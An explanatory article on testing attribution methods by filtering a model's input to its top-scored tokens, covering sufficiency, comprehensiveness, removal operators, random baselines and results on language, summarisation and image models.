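# Filtering a model's input by attribution scores: when accuracy survives and what that shows

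## How filtering by attribution scores works

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output and give each part a number, called its attribution score. In a text, the parts are usually tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model processes, but they can also be sentences or passages. A doctor might use the scores to see which spots on a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis, and an engineer might use them to detect when a classifier relies on irrelevant information.

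Nobody has a set of correct attribution scores to check a method's scores against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when an attribution looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the method or the model went wrong. One popular way around this is explanation-guided filtering, which involves removing the low-scoring parts of the input, having a model answer from what remains, and measuring how often it is still right.

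### The procedure

1. **The model answers.** A trained model receives the full input, x, and returns an answer, y, with a probability attached.
2. **A method scores the parts.** Each token or sentence gets an attribution score for that answer.
3. **The experimenter sets a budget.** The budget, k, is the number or share of tokens or sentences that may stay.
4. **The experimenter removes the rest.** The highest-scoring parts, up to the budget, form the rationale, r. Everything else goes, whether by outright deletion, by a mask token or by some other removal operator.
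5. **A model answers again, from the rationale alone.** This may be a frozen model, meaning the original one with no further training, or a new model trained on filtered text.

Almost any selection will look good if it keeps most of the text, so the budget needs to be chosen carefully. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. For each dataset, they set k to the average length of the marked evidence. They also ran the test at five budgets (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens) and averaged the results, so that no single threshold decided the outcome.

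### How the main methods compute a score

**Attention weights** require the least extra computation of any source of scores, because the model computes them anyway. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that govern how much the processing of one token draws on the others. Averaging over heads and layers yields one score per token, but this average can be quite inaccurate because heads have different functions. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show a small language model answering a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head puts high weight on the field-goal distances in the supplied article, while two others put high weight on seemingly unrelated text. They therefore use deletion experiments to learn how much to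 rely on each head. A second difficulty, mentioned by DeYoung and colleagues, is that the model has usually blended each token with its neighbours before attention acts, so the weight on a position does not exactly measure attention to the original word there.

**The gradient norm** measures how sensitive the output is to each token. A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. The norm reduces a token's gradient to a single number, commonly the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because this number is never negative, it shows how strongly the output responds to a token but not whether the token supports the answer or counts against it.

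Gradients have a well-known blind spot. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though x is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. **Integrated gradients**, their own method, avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the real input x:

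$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha\,(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, i is the index of one input number, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

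**Leave-one-out** scoring removes one token, runs the model again and records the change. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this for movie reviews, using the change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment label. Some words received negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. The lowest score was for "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. The method needs one extra run per token, and it can miss a token whose information another token repeats. A recent variant for language models, from Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keeps the prompt at full length. It averages the response's probability over every token that could have stood in the position, weighted by how likely each one is. The score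 is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the real token and that average.

The **linear surrogate** method removes many tokens at once. The best-known version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words were present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME limits the number of words with non-zero coefficients to keep the explanation short. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same method for the sentences of a context given to a language model.

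These methods can disagree badly. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues show a movie-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from integrated gradients, for the same model and the same prediction. A filter that keeps only a few top-scoring tokens would keep "eastwood" if it used the gradient norm and discard it if it used LIME. A single method can also be computed in several ways. Bastings and colleagues count six for plain gradient scores and test eight configurations of integrated gradients. So a filtering experiment tests one configuration of one method on one model, and its result may not hold for attribution in general.

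### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two measures summarise what filtering does to the model's confidence. Both start from y, the answer that the model gave on the full input, and both appear in this form in *ERASER*:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

Sufficiency is the probability the model gives its prediction on the full input minus the probability it gives the same prediction on the rationale alone. A low score is better, because the difference is near zero when the rationale is enough to support the prediction. The score is negative when the model is more confident on the rationale than on the full input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability drops when the rationale is removed and everything else is kept. A large drop is better, because it means the model had no equally useful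 material elsewhere in the input.

A rationale can be sufficient without being comprehensive. Suppose a review says "superb" near the beginning and "magnificent" near the end. A rationale containing only "superb" may be sufficient, yet removing it hardly changes the prediction, because "magnificent" is still there. A filtering experiment that reports only accuracy on the kept text resembles the sufficiency test but doesn't test comprehensiveness.

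DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME did particularly well on these two measures. This may be partly because LIME computes its scores by deleting parts of the input, and the measures also rely on deletion.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, which in practice often means that it matches the evidence they would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous when decisions depend on the explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

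Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that looks absurd but is probably right about the model. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was useful for predicting the class even though no human annotator would have marked it as evidence.

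*ERASER* reports the reverse case in a dataset of clinical-trial articles, where the task is to say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. Attention scores agreed far better than random scores with the passages people had marked (0.506 against 0.014, on a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1). Yet removing the tokens with the highest attention changed the prediction no more than removing random tokens did (comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random scores). The underlying model was weak at the task, so this case is limited evidence, but it illustrates how little one can infer about what a model used from agreement with human judgement.

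### Accuracy, agreement and probability

After the model answers a second time, one can measure several things that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of second answers that match the correct label. Agreement is the share that match the model's own first answer, whether or not that answer was right. The probability of the first answer measures how confident the model still is in it, and the sufficiency score is the drop in that probability.

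The example below illustrates the difference, using made-up reviews, kept words and probabilities. A sentiment classifier labels ten short reviews as positive or negative. An attribution method scores the words by gradient norm, the filter keeps two words per review, and the same frozen model classifies the filtered reviews.

| Review | Correct label | First answer | Words kept | Second answer | Probability of the first answer, before and after |
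|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film throughout | positive | positive | warm, funny | positive | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Dull script and wooden acting | negative | negative | dull, wooden | negative | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Not a good film by any measure | negative | negative | good, film | positive | 0.80, 0.10 |
| I expected to hate it and loved it | positive | positive | expected, hate | negative | 0.75, 0.15 |
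| The cast is superb | positive | positive | cast, superb | positive | 0.93, 0.92 |
| Two hours of my life wasted | negative | negative | hours, life | negative | 0.90, 0.55 |
| Terrible title, wonderful film | positive | negative | wonderful, film | positive | 0.55, 0.05 |
| Great trailer, tedious film | negative | positive | tedious, film | negative | 0.55, 0.05 |
| The plot is sharp and moving | positive | positive | sharp, moving | positive | 0.92, 0.94 |
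| A lazy, forgettable sequel | negative | negative | lazy, forgettable | negative | 0.94, 0.96 |

Accuracy is eight out of ten both before and after filtering, but four answers changed, so agreement is only six out of ten. Dropping "not" from the third review and "loved" from the fourth made two right answers wrong, while dropping "terrible" from the seventh and "great" from the eighth made two wrong answers right. The average probability of the model's original answer falls from 0.83 to 0.56, which gives a sufficiency score of 0.27. Part of that fall comes from the review about the two wasted hours, where the answer stayed the same but its probability dropped to nearly one half.

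The two corrected answers are gains for anyone who wants a better classifier, but they count as failures of the explanation, because the rationale was supposed to account for the model's original answer and it leaves out the words that seem to have misled the model. This is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use correct labels. An explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a score based on correct labels mixes in what people think the model should have done.

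Such cancellation also happens in real experiments. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied a related problem, model compression, which shrinks the model and leaves the input unchanged. Six ways of storing a model's weights at lower precision changed accuracy by no more than 2% on seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

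The flips can balance even though a model usually starts with more right answers than wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, with a smaller gap between the best and second-best options, so a small disturbance overturns them more easily. Compressing one large model changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming the right one. Deleting words also disturbs a model's probabilities, so something similar could easily happen under filtering, although deleting words can also remove meaning, which rounding a weight does not.

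More recent work on compression gives similar results, with one exception. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, incorrect at settings where standard metrics suggested little damage. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) sorts outputs into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether the text still matches what the model wrote without compression. Under the mildest output compression, 51.9% of generations from six models were correct but no longer matched. Under input compression, which is closer to filtering, accuracy and agreement with the uncompressed output fell together. Because the two diverge in some cases but not others, an experimenter has to measure both.

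### The inference under test

Attribution scores estimate how much each part of the input mattered to the model. If the low-scoring parts did not matter, deleting them should do no harm, so surviving accuracy seems to show that the model relied on the kept tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, though they do not endorse this assumption. It fails for "not a good film", where the contribution of "good" depends on "not".

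Even where the assumption roughly holds, other explanations can produce the same numbers:

- **Redundancy.** The text may contain the evidence several times over, so that a quite different selection would have served equally well.
- **Label leakage.** The choice of kept tokens may itself give away the answer, whatever the tokens say.
- **Prior knowledge.** The model may know the answer from training and need little or nothing from the text.
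- **Distribution shift.** A model trained on whole sentences now receives fragments, and its behaviour on them may reveal little about how it handled the original.

Distribution shift is mainly a problem for the opposite inference, that a drop in accuracy means evidence was removed. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about images, where the network's score may drop after an experimenter alters the important pixels simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered image.

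*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) examines the asymmetry between preserved and lost accuracy in another related setting, where engineers discard some of the intermediate results that a language model stores for text it has already processed. On a multiple-choice test, one compression method slightly raised accuracy even though the reasoning that should have supported the answers broke down. On tasks where the model could not reach the answer by a shortcut, removing necessary evidence lowered accuracy. The paper concludes that a collapse in accuracy is informative, while preserved accuracy may not be. Even a collapse is harder to interpret when text is deleted from the input, because the unusual fragment that remains may have caused the failure, rather than the missing evidence.

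## Removing low-scoring tokens from a frozen model

Explanation-guided filtering takes the least compute when researchers leave the model unchanged and delete more and more of its input. Any change in the answers must then come from the change in the text. Researchers have done this with sentiment classifiers, essay graders and summarisers, and more recently with open-weight language models.

### Two orders of deletion

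After an attribution method ranks the tokens, the experimenter can delete them starting with the lowest scores (least-important-first deletion) or the highest (most-important-first deletion). After each step, the experimenter reruns the model and plots its accuracy, or the probability of its original answer, against the share of tokens deleted. If the scores are good, the curve should stay flat for a long time under least-important-first deletion and fall immediately under most-important-first deletion.

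Each point on the least-important-first curve is a filtering experiment. Deleting the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens is the same as keeping the top 30%, so the curve's height at 70% is the result of filtering with a budget of 30%. If the curve plots the probability of the original answer, the drop from its starting point is the sufficiency score at that budget. A flat curve is therefore direct evidence that filtering works, and the point where the curve starts to fall shows how small the budget can get before the answers get worse.

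The most-important-first curve measures comprehensiveness, and it can mislead anyone who wants to filter. Suppose a question can only be answered by combining a date with a name, and the attribution method ranks the date first and the name near the bottom. Deleting the date ruins the answer immediately, so the curve looks excellent. But a filter that keeps the date and drops the name also ruins the answer, and only deleting the least important tokens first reveals this.

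### Area summaries

Comparing whole curves is awkward, so most studies reduce each curve to one number. The best-known summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) used for images in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here f is the probability of the original answer, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k deletion steps, and L is the number of steps. AOPC is the average drop in f along the curve. A good ranking gives a large AOPC when the most important tokens are deleted first and a small one when the least important are deleted first. The averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores in *ERASER* are measures of this type.

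*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes symmetric relevance gain, which is the average height of the least-important-first curve minus that of the most-important-first curve. A random ranking scores about zero because deleting from either end has the same effect on average. The subtraction also removes some of the damage that any deletion would do, since this damage lowers both curves.

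But the damage matters for filtering, and the subtraction can hide it. The made-up example below shows the probability of the original answer for two attribution methods applied to the same model.

| Share of tokens deleted | Method A, least important first | Method A, most important first | Method B, least important first | Method B, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
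| 20% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Method A is the better filter because keeping the top fifth of the tokens leaves the probability at 0.75 with A and at 0.35 with B. Two summary measures don't reflect this advantage. B has twice the AOPC of A under most-important-first deletion (0.48 against 0.24), and the two methods tie on symmetric relevance gain at 0.20. The advantage does appear in the AOPC under least-important-first deletion, where lower is better and A scores 0.04 against 0.28 for B.

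### Comparison with random deletion

An accuracy curve can also stay flat because the model would have stayed accurate with almost any selection of tokens. The usual check is to delete the same number of tokens at random.

*ERASER* included such a random row for each of its datasets. Its models were built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on older word vectors, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The scores clearly helped on movie reviews, where keeping random tokens lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.33 on average, while keeping the tokens chosen by attention, gradients or LIME lowered it by only 0.09 to 0.11. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention did no better than random selection, with a drop of 0.122 for both, while LIME's drop was only 0.014. On e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it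 or does neither, attention did worse than random selection, with a drop of 0.58 against 0.49. Whether attention beat random selection therefore depended on the dataset, even with the same kind of model.

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, later tested whether scores computed for one task could filter the input for another. They trained one model on the inference task just described and another to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each model they trained an interpreter, a small network that learns to mask as many words as possible without changing the model's prediction. They then deleted words from the paraphrase data in the order given by the inference model's interpreter and measured the paraphrase model's accuracy. It was 85.1% with all the words present and 50%, which is chance, with none.

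| Share of words deleted from both sentences | Accuracy, lowest scores deleted | Accuracy, random words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| 30% | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| 80% | 67.0% | 52.0% |

The gap is large, and widest when about half the words are deleted. Deleting 10% of the words at random also does little harm, so a study that stopped at 10% would have shown almost nothing about the scores.

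It is less clear what the gap shows about faithfulness. The scores came from a different model, so they cannot describe what the paraphrase model relied on, yet they still filter its input well, probably because both models need much the same words. The interpreters scored nouns, verbs and adjectives higher than determiners and conjunctions, which suggests that simply removing function words might have achieved part of the gain. Javorský and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their scores with other indicators of word importance.

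In their results, cutting 90% of the words from both sentences left accuracy at 63.9%, but cutting 90% from only one left it at about 56%, even though more text remained. Perhaps the model treats a full sentence next to a one-word stub as a pair that doesn't match. If so, part of the loss comes from the difference in length and has little to do with which words are missing.

### Results on current language models

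Tests on current language models use much the same design. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared their own attribution method with older ones on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They replaced the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. On SQuAD, where the model answers a question from a paragraph, and on IMDb movie reviews, they removed tokens only from the paragraph or review and left the instructions intact. The figures below are areas under the resulting curves. A better attribution method gives a larger area when the highest-scoring tokens are kept and a smaller area when they are removed.

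| Scores used | SQuAD, top tokens kept | SQuAD, top tokens removed | IMDb, top tokens kept | IMDb, top tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.4 | 50.6 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Gradient | 46.7 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 79.5 | 17.9 | 92.4 | 81.3 |
| Mean attention | 89.5 | 17.1 | 91.4 | 79.9 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 92.5 | 17.7 | 99.5 | 69.3 |

Keeping the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest gave a higher score on the reviews (92.4) than on the questions (79.5), but a smaller gain over keeping random tokens. The gain was 6.5 points on the reviews, where random tokens already reached 85.9, and 27 points on the questions. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the answer to a SQuAD question usually depends on one short span, while sentiment is spread over many words. A random sample of a review will therefore often contain enough of the sentiment,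 whereas a random sample of a paragraph may well miss the span.

The random baseline also depends on the model, so it has to be measured separately for each one. On the same reviews, keeping random tokens gave a score of 57.8 with the older Llama 2 7B. Some methods do worse than random selection. With Qwen3 4B, another small open-weight model, keeping the gradient method's top tokens gave a score of 35.5 on SQuAD, compared with 50.0 for random tokens.

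Mean attention had a better combined score than the new method on the reviews with Llama 2, as did an earlier method called DePass on a set of factual statements with Qwen3. Jantsch and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used symmetric relevance gain in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, on 350 SQuAD questions, but they blocked the model's attention to tokens instead of removing them. Their own method multiplies a token's strongest attention weights across the layers. It scored 0.315, based on the overlap in wording between the model's answers before and after masking. A more computationally demanding method that traces relevance backwards through the network scored 0.323, which is statistically indistinguishable. Random attributions scored −0.006, close to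 the expected zero.

Two of their other baselines show again that a method can agree better with the marked evidence without better identifying the tokens that influence the model. AtMan changes attention weights and records the effect on the output, while attention rollout multiplies attention across layers. AtMan ranked the tokens of the correct answer much higher than rollout did (0.315 against 0.147 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1), but it was no better on symmetric relevance gain (0.055 against 0.082).

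This experiment provides little evidence about aggressive filtering, however, because Lan and colleagues masked at most 20% of the context. A high score probably reflects mainly the damage from masking the highest-ranked tokens, and the model might still fail if given only a short rationale. These two studies also don't show how the largest current systems behave, since the biggest model in either had 32 billion parameters.

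### Showing a summariser only its top-scored text

A classifier has only one prediction to preserve, but a summariser makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and many of those tokens hardly depend on the article. Xu and Durrett (2021) dealt with this first in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They used a version of BART, a 2019 language model, that writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. For each token, they compared the summariser's prediction given the full article with its prediction given no article, and with the prediction of BART without any training on summaries, also given no article.

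For 17.6% of the tokens, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq", both models that weren't given the article made nearly the same prediction as the full model. Even a filter that deleted the whole article would preserve these predictions, so Xu and Durrett ran their attribution tests only on the 69.6% of tokens that did depend on the article.

They then showed the summariser only the top-scored tokens or sentences and measured how well it could still predict the token it had originally written. They reported the result as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability. The table shows their average losses converted back into typical probabilities (geometric means). The typical probability is 1% with no article and 40% with the full article.

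| Text shown | Chosen at random | From the start of the article | Leave-one-out scores | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 3% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| 1 sentence | 5% | 7% | 14% | 19% |
| 4 sentences | 15% | 22% | 34% | 31% |

Four well-chosen sentences recover most of what the full article provides, and selecting sentences by score beats random selection at every budget. The first four sentences of the article also beat random selection, as expected, since news reports tend to put the main facts first. A scoring method that merely favoured early sentences would therefore also outperform random selection, and the start of the article is the harder baseline.

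Xu and Durrett also ran the reverse test, masking tokens in the full article. Masking 16 random tokens lowered the typical probability from 40% to about 6%, while masking the first 16 lowered it only to about 30%. Yet the first 16 tokens are more useful than 16 random ones when the model sees nothing else. The article may repeat the opening's information further down, or scattered masking may itself disrupt the model, which would be a case of distribution shift.

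Ranking parts one at a time also misses evidence that works only in combination. One article about the cyclist Atherton never mentions the UCI, cycling's governing body. No single sentence from it gave the model more than a 16% chance of writing "UCI", but two together gave it a 71% chance. Xu and Durrett found jumps of at least 50 percentage points from such pairs in 6.0% of cases on this dataset and in 16.7% on another. A filter that could keep only one sentence would fail in these cases however good its scores were.

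### Two readings of a surviving prediction

When a model's answer survives heavy filtering but survives random deletion much less often, the model may have based its original answer on the kept tokens. Alternatively, the model may give confident answers to fragments that would mean nothing to a reader. In that case, the result shows a weakness of the model and doesn't explain the original answer.

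*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested automatic graders by deleting words from school essays, starting with those that integrated gradients scored lowest. It measured how well the graders' marks agreed with those of human raters using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The BERT-based grader kept 95% of its original agreement after one word in four was deleted, and two other graders tolerated even more deletion.

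This result makes the attribution scores look good, but Singla and colleagues took it as a fault in the graders. The deleted words were scattered across sentences, so the remaining text was often ungrammatical, and a grader that judges writing should detect this. The researchers concluded that the graders behave as if an essay were a bag of words and base their marks on 30% to 50% of the words.

This conclusion is compatible with the first reading. The scores may have been faithful and correctly identified the few words to which a poor grader responds. But the evidence for that is incomplete. For one of the other graders, removing 40% of the words changed the score by under 1%. Singla and colleagues compared this result with earlier work in which deleting a similar number of words had lowered scores by 20%. The comparison is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison with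 random deletion on the same essays would be. For the BERT-based grader, most of the attribution fell on the markers that separate segments of text, which carry no content and so are hard to count as evidence about the quality of an essay.

The most direct support for the second reading comes from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), which introduced input reduction. This procedure removes the least important word, recalculates the scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The paper applied it to the questions in SQuAD, to one sentence of each pair in SNLI (the inference dataset on which e-SNLI is based), and to questions about images, leaving the accompanying paragraph, sentence or image intact.

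The inputs typically shrank to one or two words. SQuAD questions went from an average of about 11.5 words to 2.3, and SNLI sentences from 7.5 to 1.5. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Unlike the models, people did much worse on the reduced questions. Their score fell from about 81 to 32 on SQuAD (out of 100, measured by word overlap with the correct answer), and their accuracy fell from about 76% to 41% on the image questions. Given a reduced SQuAD question and one cut down at random, they preferred the reduced one only slightly more than half the time.

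A reader's failure does not settle the matter, because a model may rely on patterns that people cannot see, as with the word "Posting" in the classifier for posts about atheism. Feng and colleagues also found that the words remaining at the end were usually not the ones that attribution methods had scored highest on the full input. This finding is harder to dismiss, because it means the prediction survived on tokens with low scores. If both high-scoring and low-scoring tokens can preserve an answer, its survival cannot show that the high-scoring ones were its original basis.

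The experiment's finding is limited to how short the inputs became. The predictions were guaranteed to survive, because input reduction recalculates the scores at every step and stops just before the prediction would change. Filtering with one fixed ranking is less flexible and will usually change the answer earlier. The models were also recurrent networks of a kind that few people use now, so the exact lengths are mainly of historical interest. Feng and colleagues attributed the short inputs to overconfidence. When they trained the models to be unsure about reduced inputs, the reductions became more sensible without reducing accuracy on normal inputs. Newer models may be better or worse in this respect and would need to be tested.

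### Collapsed predictions

In the extreme form of the second reading, the model hardly uses the input at all. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They tested several open-weight models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, on e-SNLI without first training them on the task. Accuracy was close to 33%, which is chance with three labels, and some models returned the same label whatever the sentences were.

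Filtering has no effect on a model that answers "entailment" to every input. It gives the same answer for the top 20% of tokens, a random 20% or an empty input. Agreement with the original answer stays at 100% and accuracy stays at 33%, so the least-important-first curve is flat for any ranking.

The same fault makes explanations look bad when the experimenter deletes the important tokens instead. Fayyaz and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the rationale and counting how often the prediction changed. A collapsed model never changes its prediction, so even a perfect rationale would fail this test. They suggest that this may help explain why earlier studies found that the rationales language models give on request were unfaithful. After they trained the open-weight models on 5,000 examples, accuracy on e-SNLI rose above that of GPT-4 Turbo, and both the rationales given on request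 and those from attribution methods became more faithful. Training changed the models, however, so the improvement does not show that any explanation of the original models was faithful.

Fluent explanations do not show when there is a problem. Before this training, Llama 2 could already name the important words when given the correct label. Its choices matched those made by humans with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 51, compared with 27 for random words.

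Total collapse is easy to notice because accuracy is at chance before any filtering. Partial collapse on unbalanced data is easier to miss. For example, a dataset might contain 80 true claims and 20 false ones. A model that labels 10 of the false claims false and everything else true has an accuracy of 90%. If it labels every claim true after filtering, its accuracy is 80% and its agreement with its original answers is 90%. That looks like a small loss of accuracy for deleting most of the text, but the model now catches none of the false claims and would score the same with no text at all.

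Reporting results separately for each label and running the model on an empty input are both easy ways to detect this. In Javorský and colleagues' results, the paraphrase model scores 50% when no words remain, well below the 78% it scores when their filter keeps half the words. In the claims example, the model would already score 80% on an empty input, so a filter that scored 80% would have contributed nothing.

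## Changing the removal method and adding random controls

Filtering leaves fragments unlike the text a frozen model was trained on, and this distribution shift can make good scores look bad or bad scores look good. If a classifier relied on "tedious" and "overlong" but behaves erratically on two-word inputs, its answer may change even when the filter correctly keeps those two words. Bad scores can look good when a classifier labels almost every fragment negative, because it will preserve its negative predictions whichever words remain.

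Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that distribution shift is worse than ordinary noise. Training never constrained the model's output on fragments, so that output depends partly on the random initialisation of its weights. Two training runs could produce models that give the same output on every complete review but different outputs on "tedious overlong". A result that depends partly on initialisation doesn't show what the model learned to treat as evidence, which is what people expect from an attribution.

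### What each removal operator does to the text

Take a made-up review, "Not a big budget, but a good film", from which a filter keeps "Not" and "good".

**Deletion** leaves "Not good", a fluent negative review. Putting the kept words next to each other gives them a meaning they didn't have in the original. Deletion also makes the text much shorter than the reviews the model learned from.

Replacing each removed word with **a mask token** preserves the spacing, so "Not" and "good" stay five words apart. BERT and similar models were trained with mask tokens, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that these usually filled only 12% or 15% of positions. Here they would fill six out of eight. Fine-tuning on a task such as sentiment can also make a model lose its ability to handle mask tokens. Models that write text from left to right, which include most current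 language models, usually weren't trained with one.

**Zeroed embeddings** also preserve the spacing, but the model may react strongly to them, even though zeros seem like a natural way to represent nothing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared partly zeroed inputs with fully zeroed ones. For one of its two main models, on a set of yes/no questions, zeroing randomly chosen words changed the output almost twice as much, on average, as zeroing everything. This suggests that a partly zeroed input was more unusual for the model than a fully zeroed one.

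**Blocked attention** prevents the model from using the removed tokens. The version in Hase and colleagues' supplement sets the attention weights on removed tokens to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. Unlike deletion, this leaves the kept tokens in their original positions. But those tokens also receive all the attention that would have gone to the removed ones, so a word with little influence in the full review may have a lot in the filtered one.

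**Replacement text** fills the gaps with other words, so the model gets an input of normal length. In one version, Hase and colleagues had BERT propose words for the gaps and averaged the classifier's predictions over the proposals. But a good generator can put back what the experimenter took out. If the filter keeps only "superb", BERT may well surround it with more praise, and the rationale will look sufficient partly because of words it did not contain.

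Another version, used by Basu and Chakraborty (2026) in *ICE*, takes the replacements from other examples in the same dataset, after excluding words that strongly indicate a label. This avoids rebuilding the original, but the copied text can add evidence of its own. In one of their illustrations, the copied words are "slow" and "familiar", which compete with the praise in the rationale.

None of these operators is neutral. Hase and colleagues compared five, including blocked attention and replacement by BERT, by removing random tokens and measuring how well the model still performed. Because the tokens were chosen at random, differences between operators could not come from the quality of any attribution method. Some operators produced inputs much less familiar to the model than others did.

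### The same problem in image classifiers

The clearest demonstration comes from computer vision. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) observe that one can easily remove words from a sentence but cannot leave a hole in an image. The "Not good" example suggests that removing words is harder than they assume, but they are right about images. A convolutional network slides small filters across a continuous grid of pixels, so experimenters have to paint over the unwanted parts, often in black.

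Jain and colleagues divided photographs into small square patches, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded how often a convolutional network, ResNet-50, changed its answer. Its answers changed rapidly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. The network labelled a partly covered flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the original subject.

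A vision transformer allows a cleaner form of removal because it processes an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so the experimenter can leave some patches out. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing, and when it changed, the new class tended to be related to the old one.

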